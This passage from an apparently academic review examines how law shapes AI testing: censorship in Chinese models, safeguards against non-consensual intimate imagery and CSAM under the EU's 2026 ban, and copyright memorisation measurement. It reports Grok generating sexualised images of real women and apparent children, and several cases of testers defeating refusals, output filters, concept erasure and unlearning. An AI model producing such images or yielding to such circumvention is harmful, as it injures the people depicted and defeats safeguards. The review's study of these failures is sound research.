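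Another design compares events in China with similar events elsewhere. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), for example, pairs the Tiananmen crackdown with the Kent State shootings, and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not the other one. General caution about state violence can't explain this difference. But a pair counts even if only one model showed the difference, so the result provides little evidence about how a typical Chinese model behaves.

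The best way to separate the effects of training data from those of developers' choices is to compare a base model, which has learned only from a mass of text, with the finished version, which its developer has trained further to answer questions. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers adjusted the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 until its internal activity matched the finished version's on harmless text. The two still differed sharply on sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure found no such difference in Meta's Llama 2. This suggests that the difference in Qwen2.5 comes from something Alibaba did after the first stage of training.

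Methods like this can show how a restriction got into a model, but not why. The same limit applies to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which identifies an internal feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 associated with agreement with the Chinese government, and uses 30 prompts to test how the feature affects their answers.

Evidence about motive has to come from elsewhere. Of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. But that is a single model, and its academic origins may also explain the difference. Pan and Xu quote more direct evidence from the government. In a report on its 2025 enforcement campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China said that companies such as 360 had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu still caution that their comparison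 does not prove that regulation caused the censorship.

Training data also matters. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents with state-coordinated content in CulturaX, a public training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. China's control of the press could explain this, but its AI rules can't, because these models are American. Some apparent effects of training data are therefore indirect effects of older content rules.

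In Ozerov's experiment with system prompts, telling models that they were working inside an American company generally made their answers less favourable to China. Models may also adjust their answers to what the user's language suggests the user wants to hear, so differences between languages need not come from the training data in each language. A cleaner test of regulation would compare one developer's model before and after filing, or its mainland version with its foreign one, using the same questions and the same stated audience.

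### Whose answers count as neutral?

One objection to these studies is that they measure distance from Western opinion. Ozerov openly uses a Western standard, under which an answer leans towards China if, among other things, it "characterizes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Naseh and colleagues define R1's censorship by comparison with American models, so they would miss censorship of any topic that those models also avoid. The Minzu University benchmark, which rewards official Chinese positions, would give top marks to answers about Taiwan that Ko counts as failures.

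The objection is much weaker for factual questions. A model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is wrong, whatever one thinks of his politics. For a question about Gao Yu, Pan and Xu required only that the answer say she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. A Chinese researcher could check both facts without accepting any Western view of how China should be governed.

Many tests mix factual questions with questions that evidence can't settle. "Who is the President of Taiwan?" has a factual answer, but the answer to "Is Taiwan a country?" depends partly on whether a country needs recognition from other governments. Ko gives both the same weight. If tests scored the two kinds of question separately, readers who disagree about Taiwan's status could still agree on whether a model names its president correctly.

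## Sexual content: what may be generated and what may be tested

Criminal law limits how researchers test generative AI for sexual content, as well as which subjects they choose. They often can't print the output and let readers judge it, as they could with a chatbot's disputed answer on Taiwan. When a test involves sexual images of children, producing the output at all may be a crime.

### Three kinds of material

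Lawful adult material shows consenting adults or adults who do not exist. Non-consensual intimate imagery shows an identifiable person who did not agree to it, and CSAM shows children. One image generator can produce all three, and it may be impossible to tell from the image alone which category it belongs to, since a nude image that a woman agreed to can look exactly like one she knows nothing about.

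| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult material | Largely illegal to produce or distribute | Lawful under the AI Act; national rules vary | Mostly protected speech unless obscene |
| Intimate imagery without consent | General rules on obscenity, privacy and portrait rights | Ban on AI systems that make it; sharing to be a crime in all member states by June 2027 | Publishing it is a federal crime; platforms must remove it within 48 hours |
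| CSAM | Illegal to make, share or possess | Criminal law, plus a ban on AI systems that make it | Federal crime, including many computer-generated images |

China's Criminal Law punishes people who produce or distribute obscene material for profit, with exceptions for medical works and for art with erotic content. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison because of its chatbots' sexual conversations with users, and they appealed. Since China bans pornography whether or not the people in it consented, a developer there can use one filter for all sexual content. The official pre-release test requires a minimum of only 50 questions on pornography, obscenity and violence combined, so it gives developers little reason to do more.

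American developers can mostly decide whether a chatbot writes erotica. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT but postponed it in early spring 2026, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). Federal law, however, criminalises CSAM, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban virtual images that were neither obscene nor made with real children, so the legal status of some AI images is uncertain. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images of children. The government appealed the dismissal, and the defendant's other charges went ahead.

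The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real photographs. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which gives them a reason to improve software that matches copies. The Act does not regulate the developers of image generators, so it gives them no new reason to test whether their models will generate nude images of real people.

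### The Grok affair

The EU went further and banned the tools. Apps that turn an ordinary portrait into a nude had already been spreading for years (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Members of the European Parliament started the campaign for a ban, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, attracted the most public attention.

Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* dates the scandal to December 2025, when Grok's image-editing feature let users make realistic sexualised pictures of real women and girls. It reports at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January 2026, which is probably far too low. Bloomberg reported at the time that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours, or some 160,000 in total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated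 from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented.

X, the social network where Grok posted the images, limited image generation on its platform to paying users on 9 January. Five days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

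The EU was already revising the AI Act to simplify it, so lawmakers could add a ban quickly. Briefly reports a political deal on 11 March. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57. The European Audiovisual Observatory dates the Council's approval to 29 June and the signing to 8 July.

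The scandal preceded the law by half a year and gave researchers a separate reason to study the problem, so a rise in papers during 2026 would not show that the ban caused it.

### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of them engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), regardless of consent and whether or not the child is identifiable.

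A company may not offer a nudification app in the EU, because making prohibited images is the app's purpose. The provider of a general image generator such as Grok breaks the law only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes to the system. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so generating it by accident is not a violation.

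The regulation's recitals settle several borderline cases:

| Output, made without consent | Covered by the ban on intimate imagery? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude of an identifiable adult | Yes |
| Realistic fake audio of an identifiable adult having sex | Yes |
| Realistic picture of the same adult in underwear, with no intimate parts exposed | No |
| Cartoonish nude of an identifiable adult | No |
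| Realistic nude of an invented adult | No |
| Existing nude photograph with better contrast | No |

Because of the line on underwear, the ban does not cover much of what made Grok notorious. Many users asked it to put women in bikinis, and such pictures usually expose none of the body parts listed in the recitals. The counts of "sexualised" images from January 2026 therefore do not measure how many images the ban would have prevented.

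A test based on the ban would also miss other ways of undressing people. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that several chatbots tested by the Guardian removed women's religious headwear from simulated portraits but declined at least some requests to remove a dress. A woman who wears a hijab may experience such an edit as a serious violation, but the EU's list does not include hair.

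The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000. Large developers risk much larger fines, and they are also the companies most able to pay for safety research.

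Banning the apps may also be easier than removing them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, though the ban had taken effect only the day before. In October, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access* (2026) found that test accounts for a 13-year-old could access 135 apps that could undress people in photographs. Those apps had 5.5 billion downloads, so they probably include many general photo and video editors. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services.

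### What a developer would have to measure

The regulation sets no pass mark for safeguards. Under its recitals, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. The provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. This wording suggests that a provider needs test results showing how likely prohibited output is, including when users try to get around the safeguards, and how the safeguards compare with the state of the art.

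Reproducibility requires repeated trials. If p is the chance that one attempt produces a prohibited image, then

P(at least one in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a generator produces sexual content it should block on 1 per cent of attempts, a user who tries 50 times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting some. Developers should therefore report what a persistent user can get as well as the average failure rate.

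Testers need many attempts to detect rare failures. If they see none in n independent attempts, they can be about 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, which would mean up to 100 prohibited images a day on a service that receives 100,000 such requests daily.

The developer would also have to run the same requests with the safeguards on and off. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a low failure rate comes from its filters or from weak test requests. It also needs a separate set of requests from people trying to defeat the filters. To show that its safeguards match the state of the art, it has to compare them with its competitors' safeguards, which would be easier if everyone used the same benchmark. A system that is adequate now may stop being adequate as other companies' filters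 improve.

Some evidence is available only after release. The provider must correct misuse that it observes or others report, so it should record how long each correction takes and whether the same request works again. A provider that offers intimate imagery with consent must also be able to collect and demonstrate that consent. It could measure how often its checks accept a photograph of someone other than the user.

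Wrongful refusals matter less under the ban, although the recitals protect uses such as medical imaging and virtual clothes fitting. A generator that refused every picture of a person would easily comply with the ban. Developers have commercial reasons to avoid such broad refusals, but a benchmark based only on Article 5 would not penalise a model for them.

Researchers can do most of this lawfully for intimate imagery of adults by using photographs of volunteers who have given explicit consent, or portraits of invented people. Neither is a perfect substitute, because a filter may treat a famous face differently from an unknown one. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could clarify what evidence is required.

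The duties of a developer who releases a downloadable model are less clear. Someone who removes the model's safeguards becomes responsible for the changed system, and whether a release is open-source also matters under the law. According to Köver, the civil society group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers liable for every misuse by others would paralyse open research. But the regulation does not define a "significant technical modification". If a small, widely shared add-on counts as one, the original developer may never need to test what its model does with that add-on installed.

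In May 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people, 96 per cent of them women. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to sexual deepfakes. Their headline figure of one in six women members also counts old search results and "gateway" pages, which lead people to nudification tools. They found live manipulated images of eight women, or about 3 per cent. They want the EU rules to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open models.

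### Legal limits on testing for CSAM

The tests described above are mostly unavailable for CSAM, because consent is no defence and synthetic images can be illegal too.

US federal law on CSAM has no general exemption for research. Someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, but measuring a model's failure rate would usually take hundreds of attempts. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in the New York Times in January 2026 that this risk discourages companies from testing their models thoroughly. She wants Congress to protect those who do so in good faith. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill that John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, would only limit the liability of developers who follow federal guidance when they screen training data for CSAM, so it would not help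 with testing a finished model.

The EU regulation comes closer to permitting tests. It exempts conduct for which national law provides a "without right" defence, and its recitals give the example of red teaming to assess compliance with the ban. That is encouraging for a provider checking its own product. An academic who wants to compare ten models is in a weaker position, because recitals are not binding, the defence depends on national law, and the example covers only tests of compliance.

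In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test models for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery. Authorised testers would know in advance that their work is lawful, and offenders would find it harder to claim to be researchers. However, if ministers authorise only developers and a few charities, independent academics will still be unable to check their results. I think this restriction is acceptable for CSAM, provided that the authorised testers publish failure rates, because every extra team holding the material adds to the risk of a leak.

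### Substitutes for a direct test

Researchers who lack authorisation study the training data or test something related. The oldest of these methods is hash matching. Software reduces each image to a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images held by child protection organisations. With a perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, small changes like resizing alter the code only slightly, so the software can still find the match. Researchers don't have to look at the images. But the method finds only images already on the list, so it is of little use for newly generated ones.

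In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. The dataset, which contains about 5.85 billion links to images, had supplied training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel used the dataset's own scores to select the links most likely to lead to sexual content and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a hash-matching service. He then searched for images similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. The audit identified 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

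Only about one link in 1.8 million was a suspected case, so a random sample of a million links would probably have contained none. Staff checking the 4,000 items of each data type that China's standard requires would almost certainly miss contamination this rare, so auditors have to search where the material is likely to be.

Researchers can also possess CSAM without knowing it, and so risk committing the offence they are trying to avoid. In October 2025 the Canadian centre reported that NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images used to train nudity detectors, contained more than 120 images of known victims. Over 250 academic works had used or cited the dataset.

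In 2024, Thorn, a child protection organisation, and several large developers advised keeping images of children apart from adult sexual content in training data, because models can combine what they learn from each. Testers can therefore learn something about a finished model by checking separately whether it produces lawful adult nudity and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. The risk is lower if it can produce only one. If it can produce both, the test shows a possible danger but not how often the model would fail.

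Another approach is to test a harmless combination of concepts. In 2025, Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues tested whether removing images of children from training data would stop a model from depicting them, using pictures of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM. The automatic filters missed some images of children, and users needed only a few more attempts to get the test image from filtered models than from unfiltered ones. Even after perfect filtering, further training could restore the ability to depict children. They concluded that current filters give limited protection when a company controls access to the model, and none when anyone can download it.

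The glasses are a good substitute for testing data filters, where the question is whether a model can combine two things it has learned. They cannot be used to test an output filter, because it looks for sexual content and would rightly let the picture through. Many studies that rely on such substitutes therefore do not test the finished product's safeguards.

### Filtering data, erasing concepts and checking outputs

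The regulation's recitals list data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards. All three were in use well before 2026, so this part of the law is based on existing practice.

Data filtering can damage a model's other abilities. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed images that a classifier scored as even slightly likely to be sexual. This also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company relaxed the filter for the next version a few weeks later. Cretu and colleagues similarly found that their filtered models were worse at depicting subjects connected with children.

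Concept removal changes a model after training. An image generator of this type starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's words. In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues retrained such a model so that a request for an unwanted concept pushed the picture away from it:

new prediction = n − η(c − n)

Here n is the noise that the original model predicts without a prompt, c is the noise it predicts when the prompt names the concept, and η sets the strength of the push. The method needs no new images, which is an advantage when the material is illegal. But later that year Minh Pham and colleagues tested seven methods of concept removal and recovered supposedly erased concepts from all of them. The methods had mostly broken the connection between a word and a concept, and the model could still draw the concept.

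Output classifiers examine the finished picture, so they can catch a prohibited image however the user asked for it. They work only where the company runs the model, since people who download a model can leave the filter out. They also make mistakes. In 2024 Yiting Qu and colleagues tested image classifiers on about 10,000 pictures and found that those trained mainly on real photographs did worse on AI-generated ones. A classifier can recognise nudity and perhaps a known face, but it cannot determine whether the person shown consented, so a company that wants to allow lawful adult images has to find that out in some other way.

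Large companies combine these methods, and outsiders still get past them. InternetUA relays a BBC report from June 2026 that Mindgard, a British security firm, got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images by slightly changing a well-known type of prompt. OpenAI added safeguards, and the researchers then found other ways around them. Köver notes that in October, researchers reported that new models from OpenAI and Google were easy to trick into making nudes. These reports show that failures are reproducible, which matters under the EU ban. They don't include the number of attempts or a comparison with safeguards turned off, so they can't show whether the companies' protection is adequate.

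### Did the research come before the laws?

| Date | Research and technology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The DeepNude app appears | Virginia and California pass laws on sexual deepfakes |
| 2022–2023 | Stable Diffusion's release; work on concept removal; the LAION audit | |
| 2024 | A study of 20 nudification websites | EU directive on violence against women |
| 2025 | The Oxford study of model variants; the test with glasses | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
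| 2026 | Tests of commercial chatbots after the Grok affair | EU ban on the tools |

Technical work on sexual output began after the first state laws but before the federal and EU rules. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, and within a year researchers had published methods for suppressing nudity and ways to defeat them. The state laws of 2019 had prompted no comparable work on image generators, largely because there were few capable ones to study.

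This early work dealt mostly with nudity, which a classifier can count, and much less with consent. The 2024 comparison with AIR-Bench found that the leading general benchmarks did not cover non-consensual intimate imagery at all. Research on nudification was growing by November 2024, when Cassidy Gibson and colleagues posted their study of 20 websites. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had by then been before Congress as a bill for several months, and schools were already dealing with fake nudes of pupils. The bill may have encouraged this research, but the incidents are enough to explain it.

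The law's effect on research methods is easier to see with CSAM. Cretu and colleagues tested glasses as a substitute because they could not ethically or lawfully test CSAM itself. Most researchers would refuse to generate abuse images even if the law allowed it, so a legal defence alone would not make direct testing common in universities. A defence would matter more to developers and child protection groups, which already handle such material when they report it to the authorities.

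The EU ban is too new to have affected much published research, but future researchers can look for its influence by comparing benchmarks with its wording. A benchmark that failed a model for exposing a real woman's breasts, but not for putting her in a bikini, would follow Article 5 closely. One that also counted the bikini or a removed hijab as a failure would use a broader idea of harm than the law does.

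## Copyright: measuring what models reproduce

Researchers can test models for copied text much more freely than for CSAM, because asking a model for a chapter of a novel is not a crime. They can also compare the output with the original word by word, so the result depends less on the tester's opinions than a score for political bias does. But a match doesn't settle whether anyone has infringed copyright, and courts in different countries disagree about that. Researchers also use different rules for how long a match must be to count.

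### From phone numbers to novels

Research on memorisation began as a branch of privacy and security. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some containing people's names and phone numbers. The same technique works on novels and newspapers, and lawsuits soon gave researchers a reason to use it that way. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 over Copilot, an assistant that writes code. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and filed 100 examples of articles that GPT-4 had largely reproduced. The AIR 2024 and MLCommons risk lists both include intellectual property.

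Not everyone considers copyright a safety problem. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for some 30 governments, included a section on copyright in January 2025. The February 2026 edition concentrated on newer risks from the most capable systems and left copyright out. The EU's code of practice also covers copyright and safety in separate chapters, so xAI could sign the safety chapter without the copyright one.

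The case for leaving copyright out of safety research is that a copied chapter costs an author money, which a court can make the developer repay, while safety research is mostly about harms that nobody can undo. AILuminate, for example, has as many prompts on intellectual property as on indiscriminate weapons, which is hard to justify if the number of prompts is meant to reflect the danger. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, a legal opinion for the EU's highest court, also remarks that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's implications.

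Safety researchers have a good practical reason to study memorisation. A model that can recite a novel may also recite someone's medical record, and developers use the same filters and refusal training against both. This overlap does not justify counting every recited song lyric as a safety failure.

### Training, storing and reproducing

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three questions raised by the American lawsuits: whether a developer may train on a work without permission, whether the trained model is itself a copy of the work, and whether the model copies the work in its outputs. Verfassungsblog (2025) separates the first two in the same way for Europe. Memorisation experiments have little bearing on the first question, because a developer copies a book to train on it whether or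 not the model memorises any of it.

American developers defend training as fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether copying qualifies by weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. In the EU, they rely on an exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out.

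The second question, whether the model itself is a copy, matters most for engineers. Filtering outputs is enough if only outputs can infringe, but if the model is a copy, the developer has to license the work, remove it from the weights or withdraw the model. Companies that release their weights would be in the worst position. Cooper and colleagues point out that if people had downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, Meta might have distributed a million copies of any book stored in its weights. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work.

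### Three ways to measure memorisation

The simplest measure is the longest verbatim overlap, the longest run of words that appears in both the output and the original. It is easy to understand but sensitive to small errors. If a model recites 61 words of a novel and gets only the middle one wrong, the longest overlap is 30 words.

Measures of near-verbatim similarity tolerate small differences. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, join matching stretches of text that only a few words separate, then discard any joined block with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the share of the book that remains:

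near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

The 100-word minimum excludes chance resemblances from the total. It also excludes some real copying, such as an 80-word paragraph that the model reproduces exactly in the middle of otherwise original text.

Extraction probability is a measure of how often a passage would come out. Cooper and colleagues take 100 tokens of a book (a token is a word or part of one), give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50:

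p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. A model that gives each correct token a 90 per cent probability reproduces the whole passage only about 0.5 per cent of the time, which is still far more often than would happen by chance. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the model, so they don't need to run thousands of prompts. Outsiders usually can't do this with a commercial chatbot, because the company doesn't reveal the probabilities.

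As with prohibited images, a low probability matters more when people try repeatedly. Suppose a passage appears with a probability of 1 per cent on each attempt. The chance of at least one appearance in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and after 500 attempts it is over 99 per cent. A lawyer with a script can therefore produce the passage within minutes, while a reader who asks once will almost certainly not see it. If a million readers ask once each, though, about 10,000 of them will.

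### How the threshold changes the verdict

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if its extraction probability is at least 0.1 per cent. To check whether chance could explain such results, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training, and also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. They found almost no passages that met the threshold, except famous quotations and standard text such as copyright notices. The threshold is therefore a cautious test of memorisation, but it was not designed to show whether anyone would come across the passage in ordinary use.

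The length of the passage matters as much as the probability of each token. If the model gives each token a probability of 90 per cent, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5 per cent and passes the threshold, while a 100-token passage has a probability of about 0.003 per cent and fails. Two laboratories using different passage lengths could therefore disagree about whether the same model had memorised any of the same book.

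In 2024 Felix Mueller and colleagues asked chat models for passages from books and counted near-matches longer than 160 characters. They took this threshold from a German statute on online platforms, which presumes that certain small uses of other people's work are lawful, including up to 160 characters of text. The team also compared copyrighted books with ones in the public domain, to see whether models refused selectively or declined to quote anything. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Alpaca and the German model Luminous did best overall. These models are now obsolete, but the study is an unusually direct example of researchers using a number from a statute in an experiment. The statute was written for uploads to platforms, so a longer match is not necessarily an infringement by a chatbot.

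In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by a group of authors, an American judge relied on a different length, 50 words. The evidence was that Llama would not produce more than that from any of the plaintiffs' books, even when an expert tried to make it do so.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Does an exact match of 40 words exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 160 characters (about 27 words) | German platform law; Mueller and colleagues | Yes |
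| 50 tokens (about 38 words) | Standard in memorisation research; Cooper and colleagues | Yes |
| 50 words | Evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta* | No |
| 100 words | Ahmed and colleagues | No |

### Whole books in open models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and others had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the extraction probability at every step. Coverage is the share of the book that falls inside at least one passage above the chosen threshold:

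| Model | Book | 1% threshold | 10% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B contains most of *Harry Potter* at a threshold of 1 or 10 per cent but not at 50 per cent, so a court's finding would depend on the threshold it chose. No threshold would help Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta, because the model had memorised almost nothing of his novel *Sandman Slim*.

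These differences are not visible in averages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, yet effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. This may help explain why near-perfect scores on COMPL-AI's copyright test meant so little. Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the 200 books. However, the researchers chose half the books themselves, including popular titles and works by people suing Meta, so the sample was not fully random.

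Prompt length also affects the result. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage was about 12.5 per cent with a 50-token prompt and nearly 80 per cent with an 800-token one. A developer who reports only the first figure has not disproved memorisation, but someone who already has 800 tokens of the novel is unlikely to be using the model to pirate it.

In the most striking experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated the entire 304-page book. The program searched for the most probable continuation at each step, so it produced the same text every time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copy scored 0.992. The researchers stress that this is an extreme case and doubt that many people would use a model this way, since there are easier ways to pirate a book.

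### Commercial chatbots

To find out how well filters and refusal training protect books, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 of them from four commercial models in August and September 2025. These are the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Did testers have to defeat a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
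| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of another copyrighted book and two in the public domain. GPT-4.1 needed more than 5,000 attempts to get started, and it stopped at the end of the first chapter. Most of the other experiments yielded no more than 10 per cent of a book.

The table doesn't rank the models, because the team used different settings for each one and reported the best run. The figures show what was possible, not what usually happens. The developers have since released several generations of models. Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. After the 90 days, the method still worked on some of the systems.

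Cooper and colleagues argue that the case for holding a developer liable is stronger when a simple request is enough to extract the text than when a user runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to defeat the safeguards. On that view, Gemini's 77 per cent, which took only a simple request, could be legally worse than Claude's 96 per cent, which required defeating the safeguards.

### Why each safeguard fails

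The obvious filter compares every output with a database of protected works and blocks exact matches. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built one that blocked every word-for-word copy of a memorised passage, but the model still produced near-copies with trivial changes. A looser filter would block more of these, but also more legitimate quotations in reviews and parodies. It also can't easily check whether the developer has a licence, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it out, as they can with an image filter.

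Unlearning tries to remove a work from the model after training. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft trained a small Llama model to give generic answers about Harry Potter, as if the books had never been in its training data. This took about one hour on a GPU, compared with the many thousands needed to train the original. Later tests showed that much of the knowledge was still there. Compressing a model can also accidentally reverse unlearning. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, and found that on average 21 per cent of the knowledge meant to be removed remained. When the team compressed the models by rounding their weights to four bits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

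Other researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed comparing a model with a "safe" one that never had access to the work in question. For any prompt x and output y, the first model must satisfy

P(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × S(y | x)

Here P and S are the probabilities that the tested model and the safe model produce the output, and k limits how far they may differ. Suppose the safe model would write a certain paragraph by chance once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If k is 20, the tested model can write it at most about once in a billion attempts. If k is 50, the upper limit is greater than 1, so the guarantee doesn't restrict how often the tested model writes the paragraph.

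The method also needs a safe model, which is difficult to get when fans have copied passages from the book onto hundreds of websites. The limit applies to each response separately, so a user could get around it by asking for a book in many small pieces. In 2025 Aloni Cohen proved that a model can stay within the limit and still enable verbatim copying.

A less ambitious method, proposed by Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues in 2024, changes training itself by leaving some tokens out of the calculation used to update the model. The model never learns exactly which token comes next at those points, so it has to guess when reproducing the passage. The method offers no formal guarantee, but developers have used it at scale. Swiss public institutions used it to train Apertus, an open model released in September 2025 and designed with the EU's AI Act in mind.

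### The EU code and the Munich rulings

The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code describes the copyright policy that the AI Act requires. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect data, to respect machine-readable opt-outs, and to adopt "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. They also have to forbid infringing uses in their terms, or warn against them in the documentation if the model is open-source, and give rightsholders a way to complain. The chapter doesn't set a length, similarity or probability at which an output becomes a problem, so developers can choose their own test.

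The Munich Regional Court took a stricter view on 11 November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court said it could "remain open how memorization works in detail". The models produced the lyrics without deceptive prompts. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* mentions token probabilities "often close to 100%". Even at 99 per cent per token, a 50-token verse would appear in full about 61 per cent of the time, so this was far from the borderline cases that worry researchers.

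OpenAI argued that the exception for text and data mining covered the memorisation of lyrics. The court disagreed because a memorised lyric serves no further analysis. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the exception covered assembling the training data but not training the model. The court held the provider responsible for preventing further infringements, although it accepted that removing a work from a trained model is hard. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, limits on outputs, licensing or retraining. Filters alone would not be consistent with the court's reasoning, since a filtered model still contains the lyrics.

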